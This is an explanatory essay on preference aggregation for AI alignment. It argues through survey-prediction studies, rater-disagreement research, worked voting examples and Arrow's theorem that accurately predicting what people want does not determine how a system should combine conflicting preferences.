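# Why modeling individual preferences does not settle how to aggregate them across people

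## What is the difference between knowing what people want and combining it?

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what each member of a group wants into one result for the whole group. Voting is a familiar example. The problem also arises in AI design, because the same chatbot answers many people who want different things from it. A capable enough model might accurately predict what each person wants, but it would still need a way to weigh those wants against one another when they conflict.

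For the *CoVal* dataset, researchers at OpenAI (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how a chatbot should respond to requests on which values differ. One request was "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal". For each request, participants ranked four possible responses, rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add criteria of their own. Under one criterion with a positive rating, the response should keep to the economic advantages and leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Under another, it should include the Islamic context that explains why people in rural Senegal practice and accept polygyny. Under a third, it should point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. No single response can satisfy everyone who favored one of these criteria.

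This example involves two tasks: predicting which response each person would prefer, and deciding which response the system sends given all of those preferences. Hitzig and colleagues already had the ratings but still needed a method for the second task, and they worked out two. Their full version scores a response by adding up the criteria it meets, weighting each by its mean rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with sixteen raters therefore counts twice as much as one with the same mean rating from a single person. Their shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that do not conflict, and scores a response by the share of them it meets. For the Senegal request, the short list contains a neutral tone, cited economic facts, a mention of gender equality and the use of simple analogies. It omits the requests for Islamic context and for no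 moral commentary, so the people who made them no longer affect the score. The ratings did not determine the use of a fourth root or the limit of four criteria. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that other aggregation choices would give other scores, and they published the raw data partly so that others could try them.

### Preferences, profiles and rules

A *preference* is a person's judgment that one option is better than another, whether stated or shown by choosing. *Ordinal* preferences give only the order of the options. *Cardinal* preferences also express how much better one option is than another, usually as numbers that economists call utilities. Someone who rates two responses 9 and 8 has the same ordinal preference as someone who rates them 9 and −9, but a very different cardinal one. A *preference profile* lists the preferences of each person in a group. An *aggregation rule* is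 a procedure that takes a profile and returns one collective ranking, choice or probability distribution. Predicting what each person prefers fills in the profile, but it takes an aggregation rule to turn that profile into a collective result.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most of them never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives reasons to be uneasy about this. People prefer things that harm them, they have preferences about how other people should live, and those who have had few opportunities may want little because they have learned to expect little. He separates the preferences people reveal by their behavior from those they would have if rational and informed, and both of these from their interests and their moral values.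 These distinctions affect what a system should try to predict, but the problem of combining remains because different people's interests and informed preferences also conflict.

Current chatbots already combine people's preferences, mostly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a learned function that scores each output, so that its scores make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward outputs that score highly. Fitting the reward model this way treats everyone's choices as coming from one true reward function, with any departures from it as noise.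 If the raters want different things, the fitting still combines their preferences, but in a way that nobody chose and that is hard to inspect.

As an alternative, Conitzer and colleagues propose to keep the two tasks apart. A model first predicts how each individual would rate a response, and an explicit formula then combines the predicted ratings:

R(x, y) = W( r(x, f₁, y), …, r(x, f_N, y) )

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and fᵢ is a description of person i. The function r predicts the rating this person would give, W is the aggregation rule, and R is the score the system is trained on. More data and better models improve r but don't change W. Suppose three people rate a response 3, 6 and 6, and r predicts all three ratings perfectly. The response scores 5 if W takes the mean, 6 if W takes the median, and 3 if W takes the lowest rating to protect whoever likes the response least.

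### The claim that capable models will learn values anyway

The argument about aggregation is a response to the view that research on value learning adds little to what ordinary progress will deliver. On this view, capable models will learn what humans value without any special effort to teach them, because predicting human text and following human instructions both require it.

The best-known evidence that AI can learn what people want comes from a debate over how hard it is to specify human values to a machine. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, had long stressed the difficulty. In one of their parables, a wish-granting device is told to get someone's mother out of a burning building, and throws her out of it. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, replied that the language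 model GPT-4 mostly does what people mean and distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average human. He expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model about any outcome and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He concluded that people at MIRI should think alignment somewhat easier than they did before, but did not claim that research on learning values is superfluous.

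According to Barnett, MIRI replied that the difficulty was getting a machine to care about human values, and had never been getting it to understand them. He accepts that understanding and caring are different, and adds a distinction between a system that merely understands values, perhaps in some inaccessible way, and one whose judgments people can read and use. GPT-4 is evidence about understanding and legible judgment, but Barnett does not offer it as evidence that the system cares.

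Aggregation is separate from all of these. A system could know every participant's ratings, report them honestly when asked, and aim only to serve the people who gave them, and it would still have to send one response to the request about polygyny. Barnett's standard, agreement with the judgments of ordinary humans, is reasonable for the mother in the burning building because nearly everyone agrees about that case. When people disagree, a function that assigns a single value to each outcome has already combined their judgments somehow, and the phrase "an average human" obscures how.

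### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the argument against leaving aggregation to general progress runs as follows.

1. As AI systems become more capable, they predict people's preferences better.
2. People's preferences conflict, and better prediction does not remove the conflict.
3. A preference profile does not imply an aggregation rule.
4. So research on aggregation rules is not a by-product of progress in capability. Someone has to aim at it.

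Step 1 is a plausible empirical claim, but how well current models predict particular people and groups needs separate evidence.

The second step has some support from an earlier report on the same group of participants. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared participants' rankings of responses with those of a model that ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure measures how often people agreed with the model's reading of the Model Spec, not how often they agreed with one another. But OpenAI acknowledges that participants disagreed among themselves on some issues where no single default will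 satisfy everyone.

Much apparent conflict may come from ignorance, and better knowledge helps with that. Another request in the CoVal data asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. People who disagree about this disagree partly about facts, and a well-informed system could narrow that part of the disagreement. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) even suggest that combining many people's moral views could cancel out individuals' idiosyncratic mistakes, so that the aggregate does better than any one of them. Better knowledge helps much less with the Senegal request, because the participants wanted different things from a response. No further fact about Senegalese households settles whether a chatbot should volunteer a remark about patriarchy.

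For step 3, the 2024 paper has a small invented election that makes the point without any philosophy. Let A be a response that keeps to economics, B one that adds the effects on women, and C one that adds the religious context. Twenty-three people rank them:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

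The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes the response with the fewest first places, which is C with six. Of the six people who ranked C first, four then count for A and two for B, so A wins by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the responses two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), forming a circle known as a *Condorcet cycle*. The rule discards the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins. Each response therefore wins under one of the three rules. All three rules used the same complete and accurate rankings, so a better model of people's preferences would not remove the disagreement.

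Mathematics is unlikely to single out one of these rules as correct. *Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of aggregation rules and which properties they can have together. One of its results, Arrow's impossibility theorem, shows that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets all of a short list of mild-looking conditions. Choosing a rule therefore involves choosing which condition to give up.

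Gabriel similarly divides AI alignment into a technical problem, how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it should, and a normative one, which values or principles to encode. He argues that methods that infer values from human behavior do not avoid the normative problem, because someone must still decide whose behavior counts and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. His deeper reason is the distinction between facts and values. People can be mistaken, so what they ought to do does not follow from what they do or believe. The argument about aggregation does not depend on either point, because the table above has three possible winners even if nobody's preferences are mistaken and everybody's count.

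Gabriel also doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical part first and add whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning maximizes total reward over time, which suits moral theories that also maximize a total. It is less clear how to make it respect rights, which are meant to hold even when breaking them would increase the total. If he is right, the theoretical separation between prediction and aggregation may not hold in practice, because a training method chosen for other reasons can make some rules much easier to implement than others.

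In the lecture slides *Social Choice for Moral AI*, Conitzer asks, "What if we predict people will disagree?" A 2017 paper by Conitzer and colleagues had already laid out some options. Designers could adopt the values of one person or group, let models of different people's values vote on the alternatives, or use only the values that everyone shares. Each option is a rule for handling disagreement, and Conitzer also asks in the slides whose preferences should count. A rule need not tally preferences at all. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command among the company, developers and users, which its models are to follow even when some people disagree with the result. The company defends this rule by appeal to human autonomy and intellectual freedom, a reason that no survey of what people want in particular cases would have produced.

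Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. Although a profile logically implies no rule, progress in capability could still supply one. Step 4 says it will not, which is a forecast about what researchers and their systems will do. A capable system might work through the mathematics of aggregation rules faster than people can, predict which rule people would accept as fair, or help with moral philosophy itself. Gabriel thinks it sensible to stay agnostic about that last possibility, and mentions that advanced AI might detect coherence between ethical systems that people take to be different, or show what a world run on various principles would look like. Any of these would be the kind of by-product of capability that step 4 rules out.

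Baum's *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020) argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a machine to find, and that designers must decide whose views to include, how to identify those views, and how to combine them. He insists that they make all three decisions in the initial design and cannot "let the AI figure it out". This seems a little too strong. Designers could start with a provisional rule and have a capable system help them revise it. But they would still have chosen the provisional rule, and it would influence which revisions looked like improvements.

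Gabriel also worries that someone who had found the true moral theory could not count on persuading others of it by evidence and reason alone, because people hold different and reasonable beliefs about how to live. Building the theory into a powerful technology anyway would impose it on them. The same is presumably true of an aggregation rule that an AI system recommended, however good the recommendation was. Step 4 is therefore weakest as a claim about *studying* rules, because capable systems may well do much of the research, and stronger as a claim about *adopting* one, which requires somebody with the standing to choose for people who would have chosen differently.

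## How well do today's models know what people want, and where they disagree?

Step 1 of the argument is that AI systems predict people's preferences better as they become more capable. Researchers mostly test this with surveys that people have already taken. They describe the respondents to a language model, ask it the survey questions, and compare its answers with theirs. Current models are much better at predicting how a group's answers split than at predicting how a particular member answered.

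### How a group will answer

A broad test of group prediction comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, who combined 20 datasets into one benchmark. The questions cover political opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality, and the participants come from more than 130 countries. One question describes a train that will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill two. The model reads the question and a short description of the people who answered it, and predicts what share of them chose each option. Its score on the question is

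S = 100 × ( 1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U) )

Here P is the distribution of human answers, Q is the model's prediction, and U is an even spread over the options. TVD is total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 70 percent of people divert the train and the model predicts 58 percent. The prediction is off by 12 points and an even spread is off by 20, so the score is 100 × (1 − 12/20) = 40. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one worse than an even spread scores below zero. In practice, Hu and colleagues replace the denominator with its average over the whole dataset, because it would be zero for any question on which people split evenly.

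Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with a score of 40.80, about as good as the 58 percent guess in the example. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, most models scored less than 20, and ten scored below zero.

Scores rose log-linearly with model size, so each doubling of size added roughly the same number of points. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when allowed to reason, and o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 at a higher effort setting. Scores had a correlation of 0.939 with results on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with results on a test of competition mathematics. This fits the idea that predicting people depends mostly on broad knowledge, which developers are trying to improve anyway. But the correlations cover just eight models, which differ in many other ways,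 so they are weak evidence about the cause.

Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026). It used 85 small models that share one design and one source of training text but differ in size and training computation. Each model predicted the distributions of answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about values in many countries. The error in these predictions shrank steadily as training computation rose a hundredfold, and computation alone explained 85 percent of the variation in error between models. None of the models was trained to predict surveys. Step 1 therefore has good support as far as groups are concerned.

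The gains do not reach everyone equally. Across 35 larger open models, Ziems and colleagues found that general ability explained 60 percent of the variation in how well models predicted Canadian opinion, but only 8 percent for Myanmar and 6 percent for Pakistan. The link was stronger for places whose cities appear often in the training text. The team estimates that 83 times more training computation could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. This looks optimistic because it assumes that every tenfold increase in computation removes the same absolute amount of error. If their slope is instead the exponent of the power law they start from, about a third of the error would remain. They advise treating such extrapolations as rough magnitudes.

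The most important SimBench result for aggregation is that *instruction tuning* tends to make models worse at predicting how people's answers divide when opinion is split fairly evenly. Instruction tuning turns a raw language model, called a base model, into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. On questions where people nearly all agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as the human answers became more evenly spread, and it turned into a loss above a normalized entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (the answers spread evenly). With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24.

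Their explanation is that a base model learns to put some probability on everything people write, whereas tuning rewards it for concentrating on one well-liked answer. Large tuned models still beat base models on the benchmark overall, because the gain from following instructions outweighs the loss. But they are weaker on questions where people disagree, which are the ones that need an aggregation rule. Even the best models did very badly on questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellian attitudes, which assistants learn to avoid expressing, and often did worse than if they had given every answer equal probability. People do hold such views, so a preference profile that leaves them out is incomplete, whatever a designer later decides to do about them.

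### What one person will answer

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested how well models predict the survey answers of both groups and individuals. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama) received a respondent's demographic profile, which for Americans included age, sex, race, education, region and politics. The model either predicted the person's answer or gave a probability for each option. For comparison, Chen and colleagues built a lookup table from half of the real respondents. Given a profile, the table returns the most common answer among people who share it, or among a broader group if too few do.

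The models predicted groups' answers fairly well, at least when the prompt asked for probabilities. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the gap between two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. It was between 0.011 and 0.023 for the American survey, and about 0.04 for the international one in the models that reliably returned usable output. When the prompt asked for a single answer, the divergence was several times larger, as expected, because a model that gives the likeliest answer for every similar person leaves out the minority among them.

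No model beat the lookup table at predicting individuals' answers. On the American survey, the table predicted 58.9 percent of answers correctly, and the best model, Sonnet 4.6, came within about a tenth of a point of that. A logistic regression using the same profiles reached 62.2 percent. On the international survey, the table predicted 38.8 percent correctly, while the models that had to name a single answer scored between 17.0 and 24.9 percent.

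A model can be right about a group and wrong about its members because errors cancel. If a population has equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, and half of each group trusts banks, a model that predicts trust from every conservative and distrust from every liberal gets the total right but only half of the individuals. Chen and colleagues found distortions of this kind in both surveys. Among real Americans, political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks, and the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories. In one model's simulated answers, political views explain up to 67 percent of the variation. On gender roles, they explain about 10 percent of the real variation and 60 to 69 percent of the simulated variation. A designer who used such simulations to look for a compromise between liberals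 and conservatives would overestimate how much the two groups disagree.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a larger model fixes neither failure. Their results support this for stereotyping, since with the probability prompt Sonnet exaggerates the influence of demographics more than the smaller Haiku does. The conclusion needs qualifying for individual accuracy, because the larger model in each family guessed individuals better than the smaller one in seven of eight comparisons. The gap was about seven points in most of the Llama comparisons, though the larger model never beat the table.

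This removes most of the apparent conflict with SimBench, where larger models do better. SimBench gives a score of zero to an even spread over the options, so a model can score well above zero and still be less accurate than a table of what real people answered. SimBench's results also show some of the problems that Chen and colleagues found. When Hu and colleagues asked the five best models about specific groups instead of a general population, every model's score fell. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice, almost 10 points, and smallest for men and women, about 1 point.

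A demographic profile also limits how accurate any predictor can be. If 60 of 100 people with the same profile favor the death penalty, nobody who sees only the profile can guess more than 60 of them correctly. The near-tie on the American questions may therefore mostly reflect how little a profile reveals about a person. This limit cannot explain the gap on the international questions, because the table used the same profiles and did far better.

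How much it matters to predict each person's preferences accurately depends on the aggregation rule. The voting rules in the earlier 23-person election use only the number of people who hold each ranking, so an accurate group-level prediction of complete rankings would be enough for them. Group-level predictions for one question at a time would not be enough, because they don't show how many of the people who like A best also prefer B to C. A rule that gives extra weight to the people a decision affects most requires accurate predictions for each person, as does a system that adapts its answers to each user.

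### Telling the model more about the person

One remedy is to give the model much more information about each person. A *digital twin* is a language model given a long record of one person's answers so that it responds to new questions as that person would. In the best-known study, Park and colleagues (2024) built such agents from interviews with about 1,000 people. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the team divided each agent's accuracy by the rate at which the participant gave the same answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means the agent predicts the person as well as the person's own earlier answers do. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the agents scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey with the interview alone and 0.86 with survey answers added. Agents given only demographics scored 0.74. In economic games, which test behavior more than opinion, the score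 was 0.66.

Later studies found a smaller benefit from detailed personal data. Their main dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 2,000 people's answers to 500 questions, plus 88 further questions for testing, according to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026). The project's basic twins were 71.7 percent accurate, which *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts at about 88 percent of people's consistency with themselves. This is close to Park and colleagues' figure, but it does not show that the accuracy came from the 500 answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins that had a full personal record with twins that had only demographics. On new kinds of questions, accuracy was 0.748 with the full record and 0.746 without it, a difference well within chance. Random answers scored 0.629 because the measure gives credit for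 near misses.

The two lines of work probably reached different results because they used different questions. An interview about someone's life is likely to touch on the attitudes that the General Social Survey measures, whereas the later study tested twins on tasks less related to their records. If so, a twin is most useful on matters close to what the person has already said, and less useful on new issues.

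Low average error can also make a digital twin look more personal than it is. Most people score near the middle of a personality scale, so a model that gives everyone a middling score is seldom far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models can infer personality from a person's writing, and warns that low average error is not evidence that a model can predict individuals. In many of its tests, the models' estimates stayed close to what would be expected of people in general. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

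Individual prediction may also improve more slowly than group prediction. In one experiment, Ziems and colleagues had models predict how particular Americans answered a survey in 2019 from their answers in earlier rounds, which began in 1986. The best model was right 65 percent of the time. The team estimates that five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times more training computation, and that accuracy would level off at about 77 percent. Part of the shortfall must arise because people's lives and opinions change in ways that their old answers do not reveal.

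Most of these models are no longer the strongest. Anthropic has released several generations of models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so 40.80 is not a reliable guide to how a late-2026 model would score. Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, and they warn that training compute alone may not predict how well advanced reasoning models or models with search tools would do. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that training a model directly on survey data brings its predictions closer to the answers of human groups.

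So far, work on newer models has not reversed the picture. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited 37 models as survey respondents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and reached the conclusion in its title. Its main runs kept reasoning to a minimum to save money. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns describe four experiments in which neither newer models nor more data about each person helped. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on less familiar questions. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer. Pew Research Center, which also surveys people, reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate how much the public disagrees. Pew expects that AI may get better at imitating real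 answers, but adds that the point of polling is to ask real people. Better predictions would not answer that objection, because it is about who should speak for the public.

### Modeling the disagreement between raters

Disagreement is part of what survey researchers want to measure, but machine learning researchers have more often treated it as an inconvenience. To train a system that detects offensive comments, developers pay several people to label each comment, then have to turn those labels into something the system can learn from. *Annotator-disagreement modeling* predicts the spread of the labels, or each rater's own label, instead of a single majority label.

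| Comment | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | offensive | offensive | offensive | fine | fine | offensive | 60% offensive |
| Second | offensive | offensive | offensive | fine | fine | offensive | 60% offensive |
| Third | fine | fine | offensive | offensive | offensive | offensive | 60% offensive |

A system trained on the majority label learns that all three comments are offensive, but not that two out of five people disagreed each time. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority labels can also be inconsistent. Two sentences with similar content can receive opposite labels, even if each rater has a coherent view of what is offensive.

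A *soft label* records the proportion of raters who chose each answer, but not which raters they were. The three comments in the table have the same soft label, although raters 4 and 5 are in the minority twice and rater 3 is never in it. We need to know who gave each answer to tell whether a system keeps overruling the same people. *Dealing with Disagreements* preserves this information by using a model with one output per rater, which learns each rater's habits while sharing what it learns about language across raters. On seven tasks, such models matched or outperformed models trained on majority labels, and their outputs better predicted which items would divide the raters.

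*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a research competition, scores soft labels and predictions of individual raters as separate tasks. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the entries, used a language model to predict each rater's label from examples, then combined these predictions into soft labels, with competitive results. Soft labels can't be converted back into individual predictions, because they don't record which rater gave which label.

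It is less clear whether more capable models are better at predicting disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models estimate the share of raters who would label an item positive. The items came from five datasets on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and which of two chatbot responses is more helpful. The study compared five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and three approaches to reasoning: an ordinary chat model answering directly, the same model writing out its reasoning first, and a model trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. It ran each combination with and without a few worked examples, and with two ways of getting a proportion from the model, for a total of 60 setups.

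The reasoning-trained models did worst where people disagreed most. On items where between a third and a half of the raters dissented, they gave a better estimate than ordinary chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. Chat models that wrote out their reasoning beat those that did not in 70 percent of comparisons, so reasoning itself was not the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which the reasoning-trained and chat models diverged. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning-trained model worked from the labeling guidelines as if every rater would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered raters' different backgrounds. Ni and colleagues suggest that practice on problems with one right answer may cause this. Larger models beat smaller ones at predicting the majority label in 87 percent of the settings, but at estimating the split on divided items in only 57 percent.

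On these divided items, someone who always answered "half" could never be off by more than 17 percentage points. Without worked examples, the reasoning-trained models were off by 22 to 26 points on average. Small language models that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human labels did better than the large ones on most of the datasets, so data from actual people mattered more than general ability. But neither kind predicted well which chatbot responses would divide people. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was at most 0.02 for the small models and 0.23 for the best large one.

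People often disagree about which chatbot response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual ratings in two datasets that developers use to train chatbots. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response in about 12,000 pairs. Leaving aside pairs on which people had at most slight preferences, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

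Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs to find out why. The most common cause was length, a factor in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting, ambiguous requests and matters of taste were also frequent. Mistakes in a response contributed to 14 and 24 percent, respectively. A more capable system could remove some of this conflict by pointing out the mistakes and asking what an ambiguous request meant, but it could not settle the disagreements about length or taste. Many of these conflicts are mild, since a chatbot can give shorter answers to people who like them. It is harder to let each user decide whether a chatbot should refuse a risky request, and safety was a factor in 16 percent of the MultiPref cases.

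Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the reward models in RLHF can tell divisive pairs from uncontroversial ones. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Reward models that give each response a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so RLHF with such a model favors one response about as firmly when people disagree as when they agree. The team also trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, either as an average with a variance or as the probability of each rating from 1 to 5. The best of these reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2. In predicting which response a rater prefers, it was no less accurate than the single-score models on MultiPref and only slightly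 less accurate on HelpSteer2.

An AUROC of 0.65 is far from reliable, but these were small models from 2024, and nothing in the task suggests that 0.65 is a limit. The improvement came from changing the objective, not from using a larger model. Among the models that gave single scores, one with 70 billion parameters did worse than one with 8 billion. General progress will probably make disagreement easier to predict, but developers still have to ask for that prediction and keep the individual votes it depends on.

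### Choosing the jury

A system that predicts every rater's label still has to produce a decision, such as whether to remove a comment. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) requires the person who builds the system to state whose judgments should count, by allocating jury seats to people with particular characteristics. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would judge the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many randomly drawn juries of the same composition and returns the median of the averages.

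Suppose raters score comments from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very toxic), and a website removes anything above 2.25. A model correctly predicts that members of a group mocked in one comment would score it 3 and that everyone else would score it 1. If the website averages the predicted scores of a jury of twelve, six of them from the mocked group, the result is 2 and the comment stays up. With nine jurors from that group, the average is 2.5 and the comment comes down. The predictions are accurate and identical in both cases. Whoever builds the system might give the mocked group nine seats because its members bear the harm, or assign seats by share of the population, which could leave the group with one seat or none.

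The jury's composition is the most visible choice, but there are others. Averaging lets a few extreme scores change the verdict, which a majority vote among the jurors would prevent. The threshold of 2.25 determines how much offense the website tolerates. Someone also decided whom to hire as raters, and a jury cannot include kinds of people who never labeled anything. Methods that model disagreement more efficiently still require these decisions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts raters into clusters that tend to agree and models each cluster instead of each person, which improved predictions on several datasets. It describes the method as deferring the aggregation of labels to the final stage, where someone must still decide whether a large cluster counts for more than a small one.

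Developers could use the same model to flag divisive responses and still handle the disagreement differently. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive examples from tests of general ability, so that a chatbot does not lose points for asking what an ambiguous request meant. They also mention a policy of refusing whenever anyone thinks that complying would be unsafe, which gives every rater a veto. Another developer might follow the majority, or vary the chatbot's answers in proportion to the split.

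More capable models may well improve every prediction in these systems: how a given juror would judge a comment, what share of raters would dissent, and which responses people will argue about. In jury learning, better predictions bring the system's verdict closer to the one the chosen jury would reach, but they give the builder no reason to prefer nine seats to six.

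## If everyone's rankings were known exactly, what would still have to be chosen?

Even if a system predicted exactly how every person ranks the possible responses, reasonable aggregation rules could still pick different winners. This can happen without a majority cycle like the one in the earlier 23-person election.

Suppose 100 people rank three ways a chatbot could handle a risky request: answer in full (A), answer but leave out the most dangerous details (B), or decline (C).

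| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 20 | B | C | A |

Four familiar rules give these results:

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | A 45, C 35, B 20 | A |
| Instant runoff | B drops out with 20, then C beats A by 55 to 45 | C |
| Pairwise majority | B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 65 to 35 | B |
| Borda count (2 points for first, 1 for second) | B 120, A 90, C 90 | B |

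There is a case for each winner. A is the most common first choice. C has majority support once the response with the fewest first places is eliminated. B wins both of its head-to-head votes, and nobody ranks it last. Most people would probably choose B, and plurality looks poor by comparison because 55 people like its winner least. All of these arguments depend on views about what makes a collective decision fair, which can't be derived from the rankings. The rankings also omit how strongly people feel, which might favor a different response.

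### When majorities form a cycle

Since B beats both of its rivals, a designer might turn that into a rule and always choose the option that wins every pairwise vote. Such an option is called a *Condorcet winner*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that there may not be one. Three people are enough:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
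| 3 | C | A | B |

Each ranking is plausible. Person 3, for instance, wants the chatbot to decline, but thinks that if it does answer, it should answer properly. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So whichever response the chatbot gives, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative.

Holding the votes one after another produces a winner, but the winner depends on their order. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. More information about the three people's rankings would not help, because the rankings are symmetrical, with each response placed first once, second once and third once. Any rule that treats all people alike and all responses alike must therefore produce a tie, and something other than the rankings has to break it, such as a designer's decision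 or a lottery.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and others who studied voting took particular rules and examined their properties. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow reversed the procedure. He listed properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have them. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of a fixed set of options and return a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the result in its modern form. For a finite group of people and three or more options, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

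- *Unrestricted rankings.* The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties. Three people and three options allow 2,197 combinations.
- *A collective ranking.* The result always orders the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never forms a cycle.
- *Unanimity.* If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places it higher.
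- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective order of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. If nobody changes their mind about A and B, the collective order of A and B stays the same, whatever people now think of C.
- *No dictator.* There is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.

Pairwise majority voting fails to give a collective ranking whenever there is a cycle. The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it violates independence. Suppose the 45 people who rank A first in the 100-person example move C ahead of B. B's score falls from 120 to 75 while A's stays at 90, so A moves ahead of B even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

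To see why the conditions clash, call a group *decisive* if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever every member of the group does, whatever everyone else thinks. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive. Now split any decisive group into two parts and consider this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | A > B > C |
| Second part of the group | B > C > A |
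| Everyone else | C > A > B |

Both parts prefer B to C, so the collective ranking has B above C. If A is level with B or higher, then A is also above C, and the first part has prevailed, because nobody else prefers A to C. If A is below B, then the second part has prevailed, because nobody else prefers B to A. Either way, one part has prevailed against everyone else on a pair of options. By independence, it will do so whenever people divide in the same way over that pair, however they rank the third option.

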